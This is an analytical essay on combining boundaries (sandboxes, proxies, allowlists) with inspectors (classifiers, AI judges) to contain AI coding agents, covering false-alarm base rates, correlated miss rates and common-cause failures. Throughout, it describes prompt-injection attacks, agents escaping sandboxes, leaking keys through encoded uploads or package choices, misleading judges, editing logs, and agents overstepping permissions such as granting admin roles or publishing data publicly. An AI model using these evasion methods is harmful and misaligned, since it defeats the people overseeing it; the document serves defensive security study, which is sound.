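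An attacker can get many attempts without patiently repeating the attack. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, one malicious web page can affect any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, ten will obey on average. Repeated attempts can also happen without an attacker. Auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, so if an agent attempted ten of them and each had the same independent chance of getting through, there would be an 84% chance that at least one would run.

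The results for Opus 5 are the best evidence that the problem may largely disappear as models improve. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test of indirect injection, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, but a random sample of that size would contain no successes about one time in 20 even if the true success rate were 2.3%. These tests also cover only planted instructions, so they don't show what Opus 5 would do with a prompt that a phished employee had pasted, or whether it would take harmful shortcuts of its own.

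### Verdicts that come too late

Late detection prevents less damage when the harm happens quickly. Copying a large customer database may take hours, so an alarm after ten minutes could protect most of the data. But a server key fits in a single request, so an alarm even a second later is too late to stop the theft. When Claude published a harmful package on PyPI during a test, automated scanners identified it as harmful, but only after 15 systems had run it.

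Other harms are hard to recognize at first. If the coding agent adds a subtle weakness to the company's code, the evidence may not appear until someone exploits the weakness months later. An inspector that waits for more evidence will make fewer mistakes but prevent less harm.

Holding every action until a judge has reviewed it solves part of the problem, but it slows the agent down. If the judge takes two seconds per action and a task needs 300 actions, the reviews add ten minutes. Companies therefore review much of an agent's activity afterward. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates this asynchronous monitoring from measures that block actions, such as sandboxes and some classifiers. It also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. Later review can do much less about the irreversible ones.

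### Why most alarms are false

Even a timely and accurate inspector can raise so many false alarms that people stop taking its alarms seriously. Harmful actions are usually rare, so a small error rate on harmless actions can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. An inspector detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It then raises 9.5 real alarms a day on average, along with about 1,000 false ones:

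share of alarms that are real = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

About 99 of every 100 alarms are therefore false. If checking one takes five minutes, a day's alarms take 84 hours of work. Better detection hardly helps, since an inspector that caught all 10 harmful actions would raise the share only to 1.0%. Fewer false alarms would help much more:

| False alarm rate | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share that are real |
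|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

This calculation follows *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), which considers a small office network. Its computers produce a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches every intrusion must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000. If there are 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expects that nobody will care when the alarm goes off. Security specialists have long known that the best time to get around an ordinary electronic alarm is during the day, when guards are used to false alarms.

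Both calculations use assumed rates, and nobody knows how often deployed agents take harmful actions. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests found six against real systems, or about 43 per million. Those tests were unusual, and each run contained many actions, but the figure suggests that it is realistic to assume harm is rare.

A second inspector could check the alarms before people see them. If it confirmed 95% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about nine real and ten false alarms would remain each day. This works only if the second inspector doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

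Without such a reduction, a company has two bad options. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Automatic blocking saves the work of reviewing alarms, but false alarms then block users' legitimate work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

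A system's response to a flagged request can also introduce a weakness. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead, and Anthropic included this fallback in its injection tests. According to paddo, every successful attack in those tests was against the older model.

People who approve an agent's actions one at a time also see mostly harmless requests. Claude Code originally asked permission for every file change, shell command and network connection, and Anthropic noticed within weeks that users were paying less attention. Users approved 93% of requests, and most of those approvals may have been correct, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But people who approve so many harmless requests learn to approve without reading, and the testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If reviewers refused the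 same share of the 9.5 real alarms in the example, they would stop only 1.3 of the day's 10 harmful actions. Trained security staff would presumably do better, but they would also have 1,000 false alarms to read.

Anthropic expects that watching the agent and interrupting it, as experienced users often do, will become less effective as agents write more complicated commands and users run several agents at once.

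### What imperfect detection still achieves

An imperfect detector can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues broke all four detectors they tested, but still consider them useful against unsophisticated attacks. Detection can also slow better attackers. In the graphical test of Opus 4.6, added safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. These rates match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had only 14 scenarios, and the size of the improvement is uncertain.

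Detection is most valuable when a failed attempt has consequences. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads the defender to notice and shut the attacker out with probability c. The attacker's overall chance of success is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × c).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and nobody responds to failures, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If each failure carries a 10% chance that the defender shuts the attacker out, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9%. With a 50% chance of being shut out, it falls to about 2%. The risk of exposure may also deter some attackers from trying.

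This advantage disappears if the attacker can practice in private. An attacker with a copy of the detector can test thousands of texts against it and send only one that works. Blocking an attacker is also harder when the malicious text is on a public web page that isn't linked to an account.

A record of what happened can limit the harm even when detection fails to prevent it. In the phishing exercise, the company could have used a log of Claude's commands to find out which credentials were sent and where, and then replaced them. But the log would also have shown Claude doing what its user had asked, so someone would have needed another reason to check it.

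## What each layer does for the other

Using an allowlist and a filter together covers more than using either alone, because an allowlist can't distinguish a repair from sabotage and a filter can't read an encrypted key. The size of the benefit depends on which harms each layer stops and on whether it makes the other more or less effective.

### Redundancy and complementarity

Two layers are redundant for a given harm if either would stop it alone. They are complementary if each stops harms that the other lets through. The coding agent's proxy and a filter that searches outgoing data for the server key are partly redundant and partly complementary. Either one stops a plain copy of the key sent to a stranger's server, but only the proxy stops an encoded copy sent there, and only the filter stops a plain copy published on the permitted package registry.

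A good pair of layers covers different harms, with enough overlap to limit the damage when one layer fails. Suppose each layer alone would stop 50 of 100 harmful attempts. If they stop the same 50, the other 50 get through. If they stop different ones, none get through, but 50 will as soon as either layer breaks. If each layer instead stops 70, with 40 in common, none get through while both work, and only 30 do if one breaks.

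Whether a second layer adds anything depends on the threat. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) illustrates this with the 13 root servers of the internet's address system. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server needs about 13 times the effort of breaking into one. But if all 13 have the same hidden flaw, breaking into all of them takes hardly more effort than breaking into one.

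Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing each layer to be especially strong against whatever is most likely to get past the others, which they call "tailored diversity". The two best detectors are therefore not always the best pair. If persuasive text can mislead the judge that reviews the coding agent's actions, the same text may also mislead a second judge, which will add its own false alarms. An allowlist is cruder, but persuasive text has no effect on it.

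### What a boundary does for inspection

An inspector can check only what reaches it. If a sandbox blocks every route except the proxy, all the traffic passes through a filter at the proxy, including what the agent's scripts send.

A boundary can also reduce what the inspector has to judge. If the agent has no mail tool, the inspector has no mail to check. If package requests may contain only a name and a version from a fixed list, the inspector doesn't have to search them for hidden text.

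An inspector that judges fewer actions also raises fewer false alarms. In the earlier example of a million actions a day, the inspector raised 9.5 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If fixed rules settled 95% of the harmless actions, the inspector would judge about 50,000 and raise about 50 false alarms. Real alarms would rise from 0.9% to about 16% of all alarms. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because the actions that rules can't settle are also harder for an inspector to judge.

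The rules must also correctly identify which actions are harmless. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a guide to Claude Code, auto mode approves most edits in the project folder without consulting its classifier. A harmful edit may therefore go unchecked until the agent tries to commit it (record it in the project's history) or push it to a shared copy of the project.

The environment can supply facts that the content doesn't contain. The same push may be routine if it goes to the team's private repository but a leak if it goes to a public one, so Claude Code's classifier now looks up whether the destination is public. Anthropic added such information after the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. This and other changes reduced the share of attacks the classifier missed from 12% to 7%.

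Finally, a boundary can give the inspector time by holding an action. Hempel and colleagues describe an agent following an online guide that includes installing a hook, a script that runs automatically when someone commits code. Many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. Their monitor, Kairos, keeps the hook on a temporary copy while the agent continues. When the hook runs there, it tries to send out a private key. Kairos refuses the request, and the inspector has good evidence for discarding the hook. Holding doesn't help when the agent needs the reply to a web request before it can continue, because the inspector then has to decide without seeing what happens next.

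### What inspection does for a boundary

Inspection can catch mistakes that the rules permit. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier stopped both actions. A rule that lets an agent assign roles would have allowed the second, because only comparing the role with the request reveals the mistake.

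An inspector can also warn of attempts to get past the boundary. Claude Code's classifier blocks several kinds by default, such as opening a tunnel to an outside site, scanning neighboring containers, and starting another agent without a sandbox. A proxy's log of refused requests is also useful, but it doesn't show why the agent made them. One refused request may be a typing error, while 200 oddly formed ones suggest that the agent is looking for a flaw. In Trail of Bits' test, the agent that broke out of an updated virtual machine searched for about 12 hours first. A strong boundary makes such searches take longer, which gives an inspector more chances to notice them.

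Administrators can then turn what the inspector finds into rules. If the classifier keeps blocking attempts to upload packages to the registry, an administrator can limit the proxy to downloads. A rule also lasts longer than an instruction given in conversation. If a user tells Claude Code not to push anything, the classifier enforces this by rereading the conversation, but the instruction may be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users who need a hard guarantee to write a deny rule.

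Tightening a rule has another advantage over improving a detector. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, narrowing the set of permitted actions can't allow anything that the old policy blocked, provided that enforcement works as before. An improved detector, however, can miss attacks that the old version caught. In Apollo's tests on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

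### Five threats to the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent's sandbox lets it read the server key, as Claude Code's default sandbox would. The proxy allows connections only to the package registry, which accepts both downloads and uploads. An inspector reads the agent's commands and outgoing data.

| Threat | Boundary | Inspection | What gets past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the key to an unknown server | Stops it | Stops a plain copy | Nothing, if the proxy works |
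| The agent uploads the key to the registry under an attacker's account | Lets it through, unless the proxy also checks the account | Stops a plain copy, or an upload that nobody requested | An encoded key in an upload that looks routine |
| The agent adds a hidden weakness to the project's code | Lets it through | Stops obvious sabotage | A subtle weakness |
| The agent leaks the key slowly through its choice of packages | Limits the leak if it limits the number of requests | May notice a strange series of downloads | A short secret, or a longer one spread over many sessions |
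| The agent uses a flaw in the proxy to reach any server | Fails | May notice the agent testing the proxy, or a plain copy of the key | An encoded key sent through a flaw that took little searching to find |

The two layers overlap only in stopping a key from being sent to the unknown server, and if the key is encoded, inspection misses it and only the proxy can block it. Only inspection can catch the hidden weakness, because the agent has to be able to edit the code.

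Slow leaks are difficult for both layers because each step is harmless on its own. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with shell commands in OpenClaw, an agent that people direct through chat apps. Attackers can divide a harmful program into steps that each look harmless. An inspector has to consider the whole series, while a boundary can limit the total number of requests without interpreting them. At 10 bits per package choice, leaking the key takes only 26 requests, but leaking a megabyte of source code would take 800,000. A limit of a few hundred requests would protect the code but not the key.

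The flaw in the proxy shows why the filter's location matters. If the filter is part of the proxy, an agent that takes over the proxy can also turn off the filter, whereas a filter on another machine would still inspect the traffic.

The most effective change would be to move the key out of the sandbox. None of the four leaks could then expose it, however well the inspector worked. The hidden weakness would remain, so the company could focus its inspection on code changes.

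### The proxy that checks session tokens

The uploads under an attacker's account resemble the Cowork theft, in which files left through a permitted address. The proxy that closed that gap is a good model of a combined control. It inspects each request but applies a fixed rule about the sender. It accepts only the session's own token and rejects even a valid key to another customer's account.

Since the rule doesn't depend on the files in the request, an attacker gains nothing by encrypting them. A content filter in the same place would have had to recognize every confidential file. The coding agent's proxy could protect the registry in the same way, by accepting uploads only with the company's registry token. That rule wouldn't prevent the agent from doing harm with the right token, such as publishing private code from the company's account, so the company would still need to inspect uploads.

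Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers could not detect that a request with the attacker's valid key came from a victim's machine. A proxy on the user's computer, just outside the virtual machine, would not have this limitation, because it could identify which virtual machine sent a request. The agent could not tamper with that proxy without first escaping the virtual machine. Hempel and colleagues run Kairos's monitor in this outside position.

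### Isolation against visibility

The best place to monitor an agent is often one the agent can tamper with. Garfinkel and Rosenblum describe this problem for ordinary computers in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*. A monitor that runs on the computer can inspect its files and programs, but an intruder who takes over the computer can blind the monitor or make it report false data. A monitor on the network is harder to attack but can inspect only the traffic.

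Cowork's virtual machine creates the same conflict. It appears to a company's security software as one opaque program, so the isolation that contains Claude also hides Claude's actions from that software.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed inspecting the virtual machine from outside. The software that runs a virtual machine can read all of the machine's memory, and a monitor that knows how the operating system arranges its data can work out which programs are running. They built a prototype, Livewire, and used it to detect real attacks. But an intruder who rearranges the operating system's data can mislead such a monitor. Each inspection feature also adds code to the software that provides the isolation, where a mistake could allow an escape from the virtual machine. And a list of running programs doesn't show whether the user wanted the agent to start them.

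An inspector can become a target because it has to read data that an attacker may have written. Garfinkel and Rosenblum treat everything from the monitored machine as potentially damaging, since malformed data could exploit a flaw in the monitor. A proxy that decrypts traffic is an especially valuable target. If the inspector is a judge, planted text can also sway its verdict. Research on AI control assumes that the model itself may be the adversary, in which case the agent may attack the inspector on its own initiative.

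One way to limit the damage is to give the inspector little power. In Kairos, the judge decides only the cases the fixed rules leave open, so an attacker who manipulates it still can't get it to release anything the rules forbid. If a judge could override the rules, the boundary would be only as strong as the judge.

### False alarms and delay

False alarms can weaken a boundary, because people often respond to them by widening permissions. In Claude Code, a permission prompt for a harmless command is much like a false alarm. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run other commands. A quarter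 of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all prompts.

These figures don't show why people changed their settings, and some probably worked in isolated environments where the change is reasonable. But Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. A more accurate inspector can therefore protect the boundary indirectly. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow rules while it is on, because they would let commands skip the classifier.

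Anthropic reports that auto mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, or about one in a task with 300 commands. An administrator can respond to a wrong block by adding the whole site to the list of trusted destinations, which permits everything the agent can do there. Permitting only the blocked action would be safer, though it takes more work.

Delay creates similar pressure. Fixed checks take almost no time, while a judge has to run a language model. Claude Code reduces the delay by reusing some verdicts. When a sandboxed command wants to connect to a site, the classifier decides once, and the approval lasts until new content enters the conversation. Checking again at that point is sensible because the new content may include a planted instruction. But if the classifier wrongly approves a site, the agent can make many requests to it before the next check.

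### When the inspector stops working

An inspector can crash, run out of capacity or lose its connection. A system fails open if it then lets actions through, and fails closed if it stops them. Failing open is dangerous when an attacker can cause the failure. For example, an attacker might plant so much text that the conversation no longer fits into the inspecting model's context window, the most text it can read at once. Claude Code fails closed in this case and denies any action its classifier can't reach a verdict on. The attacker can still interrupt the agent's work, but can't get an action through unchecked.

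Garfinkel and Rosenblum note that network monitors usually fail open, because stopping the traffic would disconnect every computer behind them. Failing closed is easier with a virtual machine, since its operator can suspend it until the monitor is running again. This suits the coding agent, because suspending it only delays its work.

Failing closed does more harm when many people depend on the system. Cloudflare relays and filters traffic for about a fifth of all websites. On November 18, 2025, a faulty file crashed the part of its proxy that estimates whether a visitor is a bot. According to Cloudflare (2025), its new proxy returned errors, which made many websites unreachable for about three hours. Its old proxy kept running but scored every visitor as a bot, so websites that blocked bots turned away people as well.

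Some customers responded by routing their traffic around Cloudflare. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) quotes Aaron Turner of the advisory firm IANS Research, who estimated that several well-known sites went without its protection for about eight hours. The inspector had failed closed, but bypassing it left these sites as exposed as if it had failed open, with less planning than if someone had chosen that in advance.

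According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), the company's systems now fall back on the last configuration that worked, which it calls failing stale. If they can't, they fail open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. The bot detector would now fail open.

A company could make similar choices for the coding agent. If a new allowlist is faulty, the proxy can keep using the old one. If the judge is down, the agent can keep editing files in its sandbox, where the developer can undo any change, while the boundary holds uploads and emails until the judge is running again. The boundary can do this only if it works without the judge.

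### Whether a tight boundary justifies lighter oversight

Anthropic argues that a tight perimeter allows people to relax oversight. It offers a container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended. If the container holds no secrets and can't reach anything important, a mistake inside it does little harm, and asking a person to approve every command wastes attention that is useful elsewhere, such as in reviewing plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully.

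The case is stronger when users can't supervise the agent well. A developer may be able to judge a shell command, but most office workers can't, so Anthropic recommends a boundary that is always on for them. Approvals from people who don't understand what they're approving would add little protection.

One objection is that a boundary limits only what the agent can reach. The Cowork theft happened in a virtual machine that worked as intended. Another is that trust in one layer can lead people to neglect the rest. Turner suspects that some developers relied on Cloudflare's filter to catch database injection, stopped guarding against it themselves, and so left their sites exposed when they bypassed the filter. In OpenAI's 2026 incident, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a sandbox meant to contain them, with some of the model's safeguards switched off.

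People can also use better inspection as a reason to loosen the boundary. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the mode in isolated environments because the classifier might let some risky actions through. The company's later guide doesn't require isolation for auto mode and describes a sandbox as additional protection. The classifier improved in the meantime, but it still misses some harmful actions, and without a sandbox a missed action can affect everything the user's account can reach.

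There is a good case for lighter oversight of actions whose effects stay inside the boundary, but a weak one for anything that crosses it. With the key outside the sandbox, the developer can reasonably let the coding agent run commands there without approval. Someone should still review the agent's code before it leaves the sandbox, because the boundary doesn't protect against weaknesses hidden in the code. The company should also keep monitoring the requests the proxy refuses, since they may be the only warning that the agent is trying to escape the sandbox.

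## When miss rates can be multiplied

The usual case for running a boundary and an inspector together is a multiplication. If each lets through 5% of harmful cases, it seems that only 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, will get past both. The argument has three steps:

1. Each layer misses only a small share of harmful cases.
2. A miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by the other any more likely.
3. The joint miss rate is therefore the product of the separate miss rates, and each further layer reduces it again.

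The psychologist James Reason pictured layered defenses as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten protections, each failing 10% of the time, would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail 10% of the time, and nine of them would add nothing.

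The second step is therefore the one to check. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) says that people who calculate the reliability of multi-agent systems routinely state this assumption but rarely test it.

Multiplying the miss rates of two layers takes far less testing than measuring their combined miss rate directly, but it is valid only if the layers fail independently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the number of tests a system must pass without a failure before its owner can be 99% confident that its failure rate is within a given limit. It takes about 4,600 tests to show that the system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 46,000 to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. By the same arithmetic, about 460 tests can show that a layer fails at most once in 100 uses. Testing two layers this way and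 multiplying the results gives a rate of one failure in 10,000 after fewer than 1,000 tests.

### The exact formula

For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂,

P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance.

The covariance measures how far the overlap between the two layers' misses differs from the overlap expected by chance. It is positive if the layers tend to miss the same cases, negative if they tend to miss different ones, and zero if their misses are independent.

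Suppose a company tests a boundary and an inspector on 10,000 harmful cases, and each misses 500. The separate miss rates are 5%, but the joint miss rate could be anything from zero to 5%:

| Cases that both miss | Joint miss rate | Covariance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −0.25 |
| 25 | 0.25% | 0 |
| 169 | 1.69% | +1.44 |
| 500 | 5% | +4.75 |

To narrow this range, the company has to run both layers on the same cases and count how often both miss a case. More tests of each layer on its own wouldn't narrow it.

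### Cases that are hard for every layer

It might seem that separate development makes failures independent. Two teams that never communicate can't copy each other's mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this isn't enough. They were studying a method in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer, but their reasoning also applies to two filters or two judges:

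1. Let θ(x) be the chance that a layer built by a randomly chosen team misses case x. A case with a high θ is hard.
2. If two teams work separately, the chance that both of their layers miss case x is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². For any one case, then, the misses are independent.
3. The joint miss rate for a random case is the average of θ² over all cases.
4. The average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how much the values differ. So

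joint miss rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the product from the usual argument. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise, multiplying gives a joint miss rate that is too low.

For example, suppose 90% of harmful cases are easy and 10% are hard. Each of two layers has a 1% chance of missing an easy case and a 41% chance of missing a hard one, so each misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5% of all cases. If the layers miss independently within each group, both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69% of all cases, nearly seven times the 0.25% given by multiplying 5% by 5%.

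The first layer misses mostly hard cases, which make up only 10% of all cases but 82% of its misses. The second layer therefore misses 34% of the cases that reach it, although it would miss only 5% if it inspected every case.

The error from multiplying can be much larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Littlewood and colleagues constructed an example in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure and each of the rest makes between 10% and 70% of programs fail. A single program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the rate predicted by multiplying their individual failure rates.

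In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the model to AI systems that write code and AI systems that review it. Systems from the same model family share more than the difficulty of the task. A model that tends to write a certain flaw probably treats it as normal code, so a related model is less likely to flag it. The failures of two copies of the same model can overlap almost completely. In one test by Bhardwaj and colleagues, both copies failed on 90% of the tasks that either failed.

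### Layers built on different principles

Four years after Eckhardt and Lee, Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B, and the joint miss rate becomes

average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

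A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the cases that are hard for one layer are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the joint miss rate is lower than the product of the two layers' miss rates.

Suppose half of all harmful cases involve disguised data and half involve plain data sent to a permitted address. The first layer misses 9% of the disguised cases and 1% of the plain ones. A company can choose among three second layers, each of which misses 5% of cases overall:

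| Second layer's misses, disguised cases | Second layer's misses, plain cases | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1% | 0.41% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 9% | 0.09% |

A buyer who looked only at separate miss rates would consider the three equally good. The middle row also shows that the two layers' misses can be independent even when some cases are harder for one layer, as long as the other layer's miss rate is the same for every kind of case.

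For a boundary, the formula becomes simpler. A fixed rule either permits an action or refuses it, so its chance of missing a given case is 0% or 100%. The joint miss rate is then

share of harmful cases that the boundary permits × inspector's miss rate on those cases.

If the coding agent's proxy and sandbox permit 20% of harmful cases and the inspector misses 5% of all cases, multiplying the two rates gives 1%. But the permitted cases include hidden weaknesses in code and encoded keys in routine uploads, which are also hard for the inspector to recognize. If it misses 15% of the permitted cases, the joint miss rate is 3%. An inspector unusually good at reviewing code and uploads might miss only 1% of them, for a joint rate of 0.2%. A company should therefore test its inspector on actions that the boundary permits. Testing it on attempts to contact unknown servers would reveal little, because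 the proxy already stops them.

Littlewood and colleagues caution against expecting too much from diversity. Littlewood and Miller showed that negative covariance is possible by calculating one from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but the setup was contrived, and nobody could justify assuming such a result for a real system. If method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, a pair with one program from each can be less reliable than two programs built with A, even though the mixed pair is more diverse. The results also describe averages over many possible systems, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure dependence rather than assume a value for it.

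### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of independence in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

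Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be chance. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were simple. The programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first.

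Difficulty is a more likely explanation for the overlap than a shared classroom, because all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. Knight and Leveson also suggest that compilers and testing may remove mostly the mistakes that only one person makes, leaving those that many people make. A company's tests could likewise remove the flaws in its defenses that anyone would notice and leave those that all its engineers overlook.

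The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They found 429 shared failures, again far more than the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

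In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. Littlewood and colleagues point out that people who took the experiment as a reason to give up on writing several versions of a program ignored this average improvement. In the repetition with AI agents, voting reduced the average number of failures by two-thirds. A second layer can therefore be well worth having even when multiplying miss rates greatly overstates its benefit.

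### One fault that defeats both layers

Layers can also fail together because a single fault or event disables both, however easy the case is. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, discusses this for the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and gives a simple model. Let q_cc be the probability that a common cause defeats both layers when they are needed. If there is no common cause, the layers miss independently, with probabilities q₁ and q₂. Then

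joint miss rate = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂.

With q₁ = q₂ = 5% and a 1% chance of a common cause that makes both layers miss, the joint miss rate is 1% + 99% × 0.25% ≈ 1.25%, five times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying q₁ and q₂. Testing each layer separately would hardly reveal the problem, because the common cause raises each layer's miss rate only from 5% to 5.95%.

The model also helps a company decide what to improve:

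| Change | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25% |
| Reduce the inspector's own miss rate from 5% to 1% | 1.05% |
| Add a third layer with a 5% miss rate that has the same common cause | 1.01% |
| Reduce the common cause from 1% to 0.1% | 0.35% |
| Add a third layer with a 5% miss rate that doesn't have the common cause | 0.06% |

A much more accurate inspector reduces the risk only a little here, because most of the remaining risk does not depend on its accuracy. Sakharov calls the formula illustrative, and real common causes are rarely so simple. For example, one may weaken a layer without disabling it.

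Reliability engineers often express the size of the common cause as a beta factor, which the engineer Fleming introduced. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) defines it as the share of a component's failures that come from events which make the whole redundant group fail:

β = rate of common-cause failures ÷ rate of all failures.

It is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics. Typical values are 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher when components share their environment, design or maintenance.

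The same split works for miss rates. If two layers each miss 5% of cases and β is 10%, the common cause accounts for 0.5 percentage points of each layer's miss rate, and the joint miss rate is about 0.7%. With a β of 50%, it is about 2.6%. β matters even more for very reliable layers. If each misses only 0.1% of cases and β is 5%, the joint miss rate is about 50 times the product. However, the typical values of β come from industrial equipment, and there is no good reason to expect them to apply to a network proxy and a language model.

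### What a boundary and an inspector can share

Sakharov warns that two different protections may still depend on the same sensor, power supply, network, software or maintenance procedure. A boundary and an inspector for an AI agent can share several things of this kind:

- **One host or proxy.** If the coding agent's content filter runs inside its proxy, both can fall at once. Several inspectors may also rely on one mechanism to carry out their verdicts. At the collider, different monitoring systems may depend on the same equipment to remove the beam. Similarly, a judge and a filter may both depend on one proxy to stop a request, and if the proxy fails, it makes no difference that both verdicts were correct. A useful test therefore sends a harmful request and checks that it doesn't arrive.
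- **One administrator credential.** If the same account can edit the allowlist and switch off the inspector, anyone who steals its password can defeat both. So can an agent that comes across the password while debugging. Separate accounts, neither of which the agent's machine can use, would remove this common cause.
- **One mistaken threat model.** The people who write the allowlist often also tell the inspector which destinations to trust. Before the Cowork theft, Anthropic assumed that its own address was a safe destination. If an inspector had skipped traffic to that address for the same reason, the stolen files would have passed it as well. Ghanem makes a similar point about software, where an error in the specification gets past every check that only compares the program with the specification.
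- **Logs the agent can write.** An inspector may review an agent's actions through a log, and administrators may use the same log to decide which rules to tighten. An agent that can edit the log can hide an action from the inspector and also keep the administrators from closing the gap it used. The log should be in a place where the agent can't change it.
- **A more capable agent.** A stronger model may be better both at finding flaws in a sandbox and at writing text that misleads a judge. Both miss rates then rise at the same time, though nobody has changed either layer.

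Such causes can greatly increase the failure rate. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated groups of three AI reviewers that decide by majority. The simulated groups failed on at most 1.3% of unsafe tasks under normal conditions, but on 82% to 99.6% when the reviewers shared a fault, such as a bad observation or a faulty tool.

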